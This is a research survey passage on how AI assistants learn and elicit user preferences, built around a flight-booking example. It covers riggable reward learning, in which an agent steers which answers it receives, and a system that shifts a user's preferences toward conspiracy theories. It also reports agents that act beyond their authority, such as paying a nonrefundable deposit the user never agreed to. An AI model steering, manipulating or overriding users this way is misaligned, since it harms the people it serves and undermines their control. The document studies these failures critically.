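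Stuart Armstrong built a research agenda around such partial preferences, which apply only in a limited range of situations. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his plan for an AI system to identify a person's partial preferences and then synthesize them into a single utility function.

If Armstrong is right, a confident answer can mislead. Suppose Alice asks for the shortest flight, and when the assistant checks that she is sure, she says yes. Her answer would settle the question if she had a complete reward function in mind. But if she was only picturing an ordinary work trip, the assistant should ask whether she would still want the one-hour flight if it left at four in the morning, or if her employer weren't paying.

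The synthesis is the weak point of this approach. As with averaging two sets of weights, someone has to choose how to combine the parts, and different methods can lead to different flights. The result is therefore a proposal that Alice might accept, not a discovery of what she wanted all along. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies Armstrong's procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, including meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences, such as Alice's wish that she cared less about money). Working through the example suggested that there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one in the agenda.

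*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that a person's values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. If Alice can't choose between a cheap flight and one that lands near her mother's house because she is indifferent, a few dollars off either ticket should decide it. If she still can't choose after the discount, the exchange rate that the assistant is trying to estimate may not exist.

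Methods for training agents to ask questions often assume that the person already has an answer. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts from a user profile, generates questions about it, and then removes the answers step by step. The model learns to ask questions that recover the missing parts, so every question has a correct answer from the start. A baseline prompt in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) assumes less, since it requires the language model to leave something out of the profile if the user reports no strong preference about it.

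### When the person is still learning

A person can also have a preference without knowing it. If Alice has never had a long layover, she can't say how tiring she would find one. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how a robot can help someone in this position. A multi-armed bandit is the standard name for repeated choices among options with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

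1. The person suggests an option, based on the rewards she has experienced.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person experiences the reward, which the robot cannot see.

Helping is easy if she already knows the options and suggests the best one more often than any other. The robot can pick whichever option she has suggested most, and its expected total regret stays below a fixed limit however long they continue. With two options, if she suggests the better one 80% of the time, the limit is five times the difference in their value.

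The same rule can fail permanently if Alice is still learning what she prefers. Suppose her usual airline satisfies her on 60% of trips and a new one would satisfy her on 80%. She tries the new one, has a bad flight, and requests the usual airline from then on. Requests for the usual airline soon outnumber her one request for the new airline, so the assistant never books the new one again. The chance of this is at least 20%, the chance that her first trip on the new airline goes badly. Chan and colleagues prove that such failures can occur when the person always suggests the option with the best average so far and the robot picks the option suggested most often. Asking Alice which airline she prefers would not help, because she mistakenly believes the usual one is better and would say so.

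A robot that allows for her learning can do better. It keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise picks the one she has suggested most. As long as she most often suggests the option with the best average so far, the pair's average regret falls to zero. These trials give her the experience she needs to know her own preference. In practice, an assistant should propose the trial flight to Alice, since booking it without telling her would be another silent resolution.

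A person who chooses badly can still be easy for a robot to help. Some people repeat an option after a good result and switch at random after a bad one, so on their own they never settle on the best option. But if each result is either good or bad, the robot can tell from the person's next suggestion whether the last result was good, and can choose as well as if it had seen the rewards. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a robot paired with such a person had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without a robot. Similarly, an assistant may learn more by asking Alice how her last flight was than by asking which airline she likes best.

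In the simulations, a robot that assumed the person already knew what she wanted did worse than no robot at all for four of the five learning strategies that the researchers tested. A wrong model of how she learns could also do harm. One simulated person, who usually chose the option with the best average so far, benefited only when the robot had exactly the right model of how she learned. Chan and colleagues did not test real people, whose ways of learning are harder to describe.

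### An answer as a decision

Despite these doubts, Alice's answer can make the $9 flight the right one to book even if she had no preference a minute earlier, because she is entitled to decide how to spend her own money and time. Similarly, a waiter accepts an order for soup as the diner's decision, without asking whether the diner wanted soup before opening the menu.

This reply justifies acting on Alice's answer but limits what the assistant can infer from it. Her decision settles the conference trip, but it does not show that she would pay $8 to save eight hours next month. An assistant that uses the decision to adjust its estimate of her weights is treating it as a report of preferences she already had. The formula for the value of information also no longer strictly applies, because it averages over reward functions that Alice might already have.

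A decision can also turn out badly if she lacks information, so before she decides, the assistant should mention anything likely to matter, such as a layover she hasn't noticed. And she can't decide for other people. The owner of the parking car can accept a longer walk, but can't consent for a neighbour whose car would be boxed in.

### What an answer conveys

When an agent does treat an answer as evidence, it can apply the noisy-choice model to words, as Jeon and colleagues do. It then also needs a grounding function ψ, which links each possible answer to the behaviour it describes. If C is the set of things the person could have said, the probability of answer c is

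P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β E[r(ψ(c′))]),

where E is the average over all the behaviours that fit the answer, and the sum covers every answer c′ in C.

A multiple-choice question has an advantage over a past booking because the agent knows which answers were available, but it still has to know what each answer means. Suppose β is 0.1 and the assistant initially assigns equal probability to the weights (−1, −9), (−5, −5) and (−9, −1). It asks Alice whether she wants a fast flight or a cheap one, and she says "fast".

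| Flights that "fast" covers | Flights that "cheap" covers | Probability of (−1, −9) after "fast" | Best booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 and $9 | $1 and $2 | 69% | $9, 1 hour |
| $2, $6 and $9 | $1 | 58% | $6, 2 hours |

The same answer, "fast", leads to different bookings because someone with balanced tastes is more likely to give it if it only means avoiding the nine-hour flight. This is another reason to name the flights in the question.

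Jeon and colleagues add that people also choose which type of feedback to give. If Alice could have answered the question but cancelled the whole booking instead, the assistant should learn from that choice too.

### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from biases

The value of β describes how often Alice slips, but not whether she slips in a particular direction. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without further assumptions, an agent cannot learn both her biases and her preferences by watching her, however long it watches.

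They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An agent that sees only her behaviour π can accept any pair for which

p(R) = π.

Every reward function passes this test, because some planner will always turn it into what she did. For example, each of these accounts fits all of Alice's cheap bookings:

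- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants nothing, and books cheap flights automatically.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always picks the option she likes least.

The agent can reduce the ambiguity described at the start, where several exchange rates fit the same booking, by seeing new choices, but it can't reduce this one that way. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, and it still can't identify the reward function.

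The agent can't just choose the simplest account either. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. In any reasonable programming language, the three accounts above are among the simplest possible. A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible account also gives one that is about as simple but has the opposite preferences.

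To rule out such accounts, the agent needs assumptions about which preferences are plausible or which behaviour is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

The result also applies to answers, because speaking is behaviour. If Alice says "fast", a planner that makes her say "fast" whatever she wants fits her answer perfectly. To learn from her answer, the assistant has to assume something about how she answers, such as that she usually says what she wants when someone asks her a clear question about her own trip and she has nobody to impress. This assumption is more plausible than the assumption that she always books what she wants.

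An example from the same paper shows when asking would fail. Another Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose because he is playing so confidently. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but either would explain her call. A candid answer would settle which one she has, but if she is trying to flatter Bob, she has a reason not to give one.

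People's judgments of themselves are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that some change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument for the other side. So an agent can't treat self-assessment as the final truth, but it can still learn from it by varying the order of the questions and looking for answers that stay the same.

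Answers may be most useful when combined with behaviour. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah described an attempt to learn simulated people's biases and reward functions together. Without extra assumptions, agents that acted on the learned rewards scored about zero on average. Shah and colleagues had to assume either that the people were close to rational or that the rewards were known for some of the tasks. In the second case, the program learned the biases from those tasks and then used them to interpret behaviour on the rest. If Alice answers carefully about a few trips, her answers could serve as the known rewards and help the assistant interpret her other bookings.

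### When biases help

A person's biases can make her behaviour more informative to an agent that models them correctly. A perfectly rational Alice takes the $1 flight over the $2 flight whether a dollar is worth five hours to her or nine. If she sometimes makes mistakes, with β = 0.1 and weights that add up to −10, she picks the $2 flight about 46% of the time when a dollar is worth five hours and 38% when it is worth nine. Over many bookings, an assistant that knows β could tell which value she holds.

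Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people who had biases including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. In 20 small random environments, every type of bias except one modelled on loss aversion had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In a driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whatever speed they prefer, while a short-sighted driver who likes to go fast starts to pass on the right.

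This only works if the agent knows about the bias. When Chan, Critch and Dragan modelled people with systematic biases as merely noisy, the results could be worse than if the agent had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. The agent did better when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength. They used simulations partly because they would have had nothing to check real people's inferred rewards against, since what people report about their own rewards may also be biased.

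### Leading questions

The agent can also bias what it learns by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that learns its reward function while already trying to maximize it. In their example, a child will become whatever a parent recommends. The mother would say banker and the father doctor. The child would find it easier to succeed as a banker, so it can ask the mother to get that recommendation.

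Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions changes the reward function that it can expect to learn. To rule this out, the sum

Σ P(h | π) e(h)

has to be the same for every policy π. Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions the agent considers possible after that history. A question may move the agent's beliefs in either direction, but the agent must not be able to predict which way they will move on average.

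Suppose Alice is equally likely to want the $1 flight or the faster $9 flight. If the assistant asks neutrally, she answers accurately. If it says, "Most people are happy to save $8. Shall I book the $1 flight?", she always agrees when she wants the $1 flight, and agrees 80% of the time when she wants the $9 flight.

| Wording | Chance that she chooses the $1 flight | Average belief that she wants it, if the assistant accepts every answer | The same, if it allows for the wording |
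|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leading | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Suppose the assistant expects a reward of 10 if it concludes she wants the cheap flight and 4 if it concludes she wants the fast one. If it accepts every answer, its expected reward is 7 with the neutral question and 9.4 with the leading one. It gains by steering her, although her preference is the same in both cases.

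If the assistant allows for the leading wording, a "yes" raises its belief that she wants the cheap flight only to about 56%, while a "no" lowers it to zero. Its expected belief before she answers is still 50%, so it can't gain by pushing her toward the reward that is easier to earn, and the leading wording only makes her answer less informative.

An assistant can keep its average belief stable and still manipulate what it learns. If it secretly swaps the labels on the two buttons that Alice can press, its average belief remains 50%, but it learns the opposite of what she means. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, calling a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter.

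A small grid-world experiment tested what happens without this condition. When the agent knew that the mother would say banker, it still went to ask her, because only an actual answer counted. This lowered its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. When both parents would have said doctor, it avoided them and went straight for the money. It then scored −0.1 on the correct reward function, compared with 0.9 for an agent that acted on the advice it would have received. An assistant with the same flaw might ask Alice to confirm what it already knows, or avoid a question because the answer would be inconvenient.

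The better agent in these tests used a counterfactual rule, acting on what it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. For Alice, the default could be to ask a neutral question. An assistant that had asked a leading question would then have to estimate how she would have answered the neutral one. This requires a good model of Alice and a precise definition of a neutral question. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. A designer who wants to be able to correct the process later has to accept some of this risk.

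### Questions that change the person

The agent can allow for the effect of a question's wording if the question changes only Alice's answer, but the question may also change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the agent does.

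In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but seeing them changes his rating to 100. If each step is scored by what he wants at that moment, three steps add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The best policy over any period longer than two steps is therefore to convert him. The system reads Bob's preferences correctly throughout, so a more accurate model of his answers would not prevent this.

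Even a neutral question about an unchanged preference can affect what the person does next. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as planning a trip or choosing a flat. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements in the instructions.

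| | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people feel better understood and ask for fewer changes based on taste. But people also checked the answers less, especially the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. The faulty answers still respected the preferences people had just expressed. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a lock themselves, then recommend one that arrives after their deadline.

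Zheng and colleagues cannot tell whether the questions or the more personal answers caused the effect. The participants also did not have to live with their decisions. The study found no significant difference in how often participants named the error when they asked for changes. Still, the result matters for any plan that relies on corrections to catch what questions miss. Alice's answer about price and speed does not confirm that the flight arrives before the wedding, so the assistant has to check that itself.

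### How long an answer lasts

If Alice answers "Book the $9 flight," she has settled only that booking. An agent that turns her answer into a standing rule, such as "always book the fastest flight," claims more authority than she gave it. If she does state a rule, the agent needs to know which trips it covers and whether she can override it on the spot.

Carroll and colleagues describe another Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may have changed her mind, or this may be the kind of moment the instruction was meant for. Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't distinguish the two, since she would say yes in both cases.

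| Whose preferences count | What the assistant does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's when she made the rule | Refuses | She can never legitimately change her mind |
| Alice's now | Orders the food | The rule fails when she needs it |
| Alice's at the end | Whatever leaves her satisfied | It may talk her out of her health concerns |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the agent doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. Yet Carroll and colleagues note that people help each other acceptably without a complete theory. When Alice makes her rule, the agent could sensibly ask how she wants to be able to cancel it, for instance only after a day's delay.

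For ordinary preferences, the assistant can compare the value of a new answer with the query cost. Suppose Alice has just confirmed that she wants fast flights, and there is a 2% chance each month that she switches between her two reward functions. After five months, the chance that the old answer is wrong is about 9%. A wrong booking loses 64 points, so a new answer is worth about 5.9 points. The assistant should ask again on the first trip after about five months if the query cost is 5 points, or after about ten months if it is 10 points.

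Asking again in response to events is often better than asking on a fixed schedule. The assistant should consider asking again if Alice corrects a booking, if her circumstances change, or if a trip differs from the ones she had in mind.

But repeating the question is not always enough. Carroll and colleagues warn of lock-in, where an agent shapes a person's preferences and the person then endorses the result each time the agent checks. Something similar can happen without any manipulation. If the assistant has booked the same airline for two years, Alice may say she is happy with it because she has forgotten what the others are like. A better plan is to suggest a different airline for one trip and ask her afterwards.

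## Whether language-model agents ask when they should

An assistant that runs on a language model receives Alice's request as a sentence, and her habits as a list of past bookings or short notes from a memory system. Neither comes with an explicit reward function, with weights such as (−1, −9), so the assistant can't simply calculate two regrets and compare them. Usually the language model reads all the text together and writes its next action. Whatever rule resolves a conflict between the request and the records is hidden inside the model.

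Different models settle such conflicts differently. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, when people's written instructions and earlier choices led to different predictions, Claude followed the prediction from the instructions 67% of the time. GPT did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases. Someone who switched assistants could get a different unstated rule without knowing it.

The records may also contain preferences that the user never had. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that recommended audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user changed the subject, but a memory system called LangMem stored the recommendation as the user's choice. If this user later asked for a celebrity's reading, the assistant would see a conflict where there was none. In another case, an assistant suggested booking campsites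 automatically, but the user never agreed. With only that suggestion in memory, all three agents later went ahead with a booking that required a $95 nonrefundable deposit.

An agent can apply even a genuine preference too broadly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that agents treat a stored preference as a standing instruction. An agent can gradually come to treat a user's preference for fast checkout as permission to buy things without confirmation. It then stops asking the question that could have corrected its mistake.

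### Details to infer and details to ask about

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can distinguish between what they can learn from a user's history and what they have to ask. The agents operate a simulated iPhone whose 26 apps contain the data of a fictional user, Jordan Avery. They receive a log of 3,051 past events and can tap, type, swipe or send Jordan a question. Claude Sonnet 5 plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

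Each of the 130 tasks leaves something out. If Jordan says, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow," the agent can find the usual restaurant in the log, so asking about it would waste Jordan's time. The time and the number of guests aren't in the log, so the agent has to ask for them. Where possible, the researchers gave the details that the agent had to ask about values that differed from the app's defaults, which made it hard to succeed by accepting the defaults.

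The agents' questions were scored on recall and precision. Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of its requests that covered a new detail of this kind. Suppose an agent is booking a table for Jordan, and the only ask-only details are the restaurant and the number of guests. If the agent asks which restaurant to book, then asks for the time twice and never asks about the number of guests, its recall is 50% and its precision is 33%.

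| Agent | Required actions completed | Tasks fully correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 48% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 39% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 36% | 24% | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 86% | 36% | 16% | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 78% | 32% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80% | 30% | 11% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78% | 26% | 21% | 71% |

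Claude Opus 5 did best, but it asked about only 44.3% of the details it had no other way of knowing. The agents could operate the phone well, and their questions were almost always clear and easy to answer. Their main weakness was in recognizing when to ask, and lucky guesses hid some of it. Kimi K3 asked about 16% of the details it could learn only by asking, but in tasks with such details, it got an average of 39% of them right.

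Ning and colleagues examined every failed task of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Sometimes the agent didn't notice that it had a choice. When Jordan asked for a round trip "for a few days coming up", the agent accepted the dates already in the form. In other cases, the agent noticed the gap and guessed. For a ride "with friends", it assumed a group of at most four and booked a car one seat short for the actual group of five. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning, then found reasons to guess instead.

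The agents already had instructions to ask when a detail mattered and they could not settle it confidently. Adding a separate step before the task, in which the agent listed whatever the log left open and asked about it, had much more effect. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 26% to 85%, and the share of tasks it got fully right rose from 39% to 54%, but its precision fell from 60% to 42.5%. By these figures, it made roughly ten extra requests for each additional task it got right. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failed task does. The benchmark doesn't measure this, and counts booking the wrong restaurant the same as booking the wrong flight.

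More history did not help the agents recognize what they had to ask. As Qwen3.8-27B received more of the log, it asked fewer unnecessary questions, but its recall also fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

Developers also publish rules for their models, but a rule used in training may be no more reliable than one in a prompt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude and plays a crucial role in Claude's training, but it acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to it. Such a document is evidence of what a developer wants, but finding out whether the model asks requires testing it.

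iPrefBench has only one fictional user, though a check of 89 of the simulated Jordan's answers found only three faulty ones. A more important limitation is that whenever the log gave weak or mixed evidence for a preference, the researchers revised the data until the preference was clear. The benchmark therefore leaves out most of the cases in which an agent has some evidence but not enough, and these are the cases where it is hardest to judge whether a question is worth asking.

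### Missing information is not conflict

Jordan's restaurant request lacks a time, whereas Alice's words conflict with her history. Eleven iPrefBench tasks involve this kind of conflict. In one type, a user who normally takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one. Ning and colleagues count following the request as correct, so asking about the contradiction would only lower the agent's precision.

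The agents got fewer personal details right in these tasks than in the benchmark as a whole. The same was true of ten tasks in which the user's habits had recently changed. In 13 other tasks, where the user's preferred option was unavailable, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual. They seem to respond more readily to an obstacle on the screen than to a contradiction in the records.

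Other tests from 2026 also decide in advance what the agent should do:

- Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *PACE*, wrote 3,249 requests that look reasonable until the agent checks them against stored facts. If a user wants a seafood restaurant for an outing with a friend who is allergic to shellfish, the agent should decline and explain why.
- *PairPref* (2026) covers situations in which a stored preference is still valid but should not guide the answer. The agent picks one of four replies, and none of them is a question.
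- *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes cases where a user has updated a preference, and the agent should follow the newer one.
- *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) does include asking. The agent can keep a memory, use it once, check it against an outside source or ask the user, for instance when a correction is ambiguous.

CAPTURE also asks about contradictions, at a rate of 7.8% in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, but its questions are about what to keep in memory. None of these tests measures whether an agent asks when a clear request contradicts a stored preference, so the evidence about conflicts like Alice's is indirect.

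The closest evidence comes from 541 cases from Yang and colleagues, in which stored records contradict one another. In some, what the user reported differs from what a system inferred from the user's behaviour. The request doesn't indicate which record to follow. Two language models rated each response from 0 to 4 on five abilities, including noticing the conflict and asking a question that would help settle it.

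All five models scored lowest on asking, even when given all the relevant records. When a user's habits kept changing, the models averaged about 3.5 out of 4 for reporting the history accurately but less than 0.7 for their questions. So an agent can describe a contradiction correctly and still give advice as if it had resolved it. However, the ratings don't subtract a penalty for asking, so a low score doesn't prove that a question would have been worthwhile.

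Fixed rules did not solve the problem. When preferences depended on context, choosing the most common value in memory produced a tie in 28% of cases. Yang and colleagues then had the model choose one of six actions before writing its reply: commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask, verify, defer or suggest a reversible trial. This helped Claude Sonnet 5 match its advice to the evidence and improved GPT-4o's questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gained little overall.

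### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant called REVOIR that estimates the value of information using written hypotheses instead of numerical reward functions. At each turn, it does the following:

1. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each one fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores into weights that add up to one.
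2. The model drafts an action and rates how good it would be under each hypothesis. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. The model drafts several questions. For each question, it plays a user with each of the hypothetical intentions and writes that user's answer. REVOIR then updates its weights, drafts a new action and rates it.
4. REVOIR averages those ratings and subtracts the cost of the messages. If the best question is worth more than acting now, it asks.

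If the user can correct a wrong action, REVOIR also simulates the correction and includes the gain from a second attempt in the value of acting now.

For Alice, REVOIR might give a weight of 0.7 to "she needs to arrive quickly today" and 0.3 to "she misspoke and wants a cheap flight". Suppose the $9 flight is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and nothing under the second, so booking it has an expected value of 0.7. If her answer would show which hypothesis is true, asking is worth 1 minus the penalty for asking, so REVOIR asks if that penalty is below 0.3. If Alice could instead correct a wrong booking with a penalty of 0.05, booking first would be worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.985. Asking would then be better only if its penalty were below 0.015.

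Unlike weights on money and time, written hypotheses can include the reason for a conflict. One hypothesis can be that Alice has a wedding this evening and another that she has changed her mind, even though both lead to the $9 flight. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous or incomplete requests, not on requests that contradicted a user's history.

### REVOIR and ambiguous questions

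In the first experiment, the assistant answered questions from a 2,000-question set called CondAmbigQA, such as "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" The answer is Edmund Gwenn if the user means the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough if the user means the 1994 remake. A language model played the user, who had one meaning in mind, and a judge model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. For REVOIR, messages carried no penalty up to a word limit and an increasing penalty beyond it.

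The comparison included ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Two other assistants used the same kind of hypotheses as REVOIR, but one chose questions for their information gain and the other asked until its entropy was low enough. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Method | Questions when the first answer was final | Correctness | Questions plus corrections when the user could correct | Correctness |
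|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Information gain, high word limit | 9.1 | 0.54 | 10.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, low word limit | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, high word limit | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.9 | 0.56 |

The methods that asked questions differed little in correctness. An assistant that already had the right answer and only had to put it in its own words scored 0.62, so there was little room for improvement. REVOIR's main advantage here was achieving a similar result with fewer interruptions. With the high word limit, it also relied on corrections when they were available and bothered the user less in total. With the low limit, the total rose slightly.

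The difference in correctness was clearer with larger models. When the first answer was final, REVOIR beat every version of ReAct with both Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini. The information-gain and entropy methods came close to REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

More reasoning did not make plain agents better at asking questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models spend the extra effort on writing a better answer rather than on working out whether they need more information.

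Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several interpretations in one answer instead of asking which was meant. When asked about Santa, for example, it listed actors from four versions of the story. With more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the judge did not penalize length. The bartender in the earlier experiment could likewise list all four drinks. But an assistant can't book all four flights, so this result is little evidence of how well an agent would do on tasks where it has to choose.

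The simulated user is another reason for caution. Nine people read some of the conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections. REVOIR did cope with a user who answered a fifth of its questions with unhelpful remarks such as "Just go with your best guess."

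### REVOIR in the kitchen

The second experiment used ADAPT, a text-based household with more than 230 objects. The assistant carries out tasks such as making an omelette for breakfast, and the user has preferences that the request doesn't mention, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of those preferences that the final result satisfies.

REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users whose profiles appeared as examples in its prompt and 56.0% for new users. A policy that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked.

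The examples account for part of this lead. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5%, close to the assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. REVOIR was at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask as they cooked. But it had the advantage of rating its plans with the benchmark's scoring formula, applied to its guesses about the user's preferences.

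The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so a question was worthwhile if it was expected to raise the share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points. With a penalty this small, REVOIR apparently asked few questions because it estimated that most further ones would make almost no difference to the meal.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together. It also depends on the language model to generate the right hypotheses. If none of them mentions Alice's mother, no simulated answer will reveal that Alice wants to land near her mother's house. Both experiments used simulated users, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step.

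### Several agents and one person

Alice may have one agent booking flights, another comparing insurance and a third planning a party. Each can have a good question, but she can't answer them all at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person and each lack one piece of information.

In each period, an agent can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question and withdraw it if a search finds the answer first. The person is available in each period with probability a and can answer one question at a time. Every period of delay, search, question and answer adds a penalty, and the aim is to keep the expected total low.

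Searching can also resolve a conflict. A wedding invitation in Alice's email would explain why she suddenly wants the fastest flight. But the invitation may not be there, and each failed search makes this more likely. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and a search finds it with probability α when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

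With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two.

If the agent has no other work and its question is already waiting, it should search again while the person is away as long as

q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

Here c is the cost of a search, η the cost of an answer, and w the cost of one period's delay. A successful search makes an answer unnecessary and avoids an expected wait of 1/a periods. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent in the example should stop searching after five failures.

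### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

It might seem that an agent with other work to do can afford to put off its question. Wang and colleagues show that it can instead gain by asking earlier. Suppose the person is available half the time, and a single search, which costs 0.1, shows whether the records contain the answer. The chance that they do is 50%. Sending a question, getting an answer and each period of delay cost 1 apiece. The expected totals are:

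| Other work left | Search first, then ask if necessary | Ask first, then search if the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because it would otherwise spend the time waiting. An agent with work left should ask first, because if the person replies at once, the agent finishes its work in the same period, whereas a search would delay it. Asking first makes the person 75% likely to have to answer, up from 50%, but it is still better overall. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention.

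This result depends on the agent being able to keep searching after it asks and to withdraw its question. If asking ended the search, the same agent would do better to search first.

### Why agents cannot rank their questions separately

A simple way to share a person's attention would be to give each question a priority based on its own task and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such ranking is always optimal. Their example has three tasks and a person who is always available:

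- Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the answer.
- Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance.
- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person knows the answer.

| Tasks waiting | Expected cost if the person answers A first | If B first | If C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

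With only A and B, the person should answer A's urgent question first while B's agent searches. When C joins them, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for C. If the person answered A first, both B and C would probably still be waiting. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score based on each task alone can't produce both orders.

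Finding the best plan for all the tasks together quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each new task. The researchers' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves the problem for every task alone and for every pair. If Vᵢ is the lowest expected cost of task i with the person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ is the lowest cost of tasks i and j when they share the person, the cost of sharing is

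Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ.

The policy estimates the total future cost by adding all the single-task costs and all the pairwise costs of sharing, Δᵢⱼ. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. For two tasks that only need an answer from the person, Δᵢⱼ is the smaller delay cost divided by a. If the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time (a = 0.5), the less urgent task waits an average of two extra periods, so Δᵢⱼ is 2.

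The estimate is exact when no more than two tasks still lack information. When searching can no longer help, the policy's expected cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

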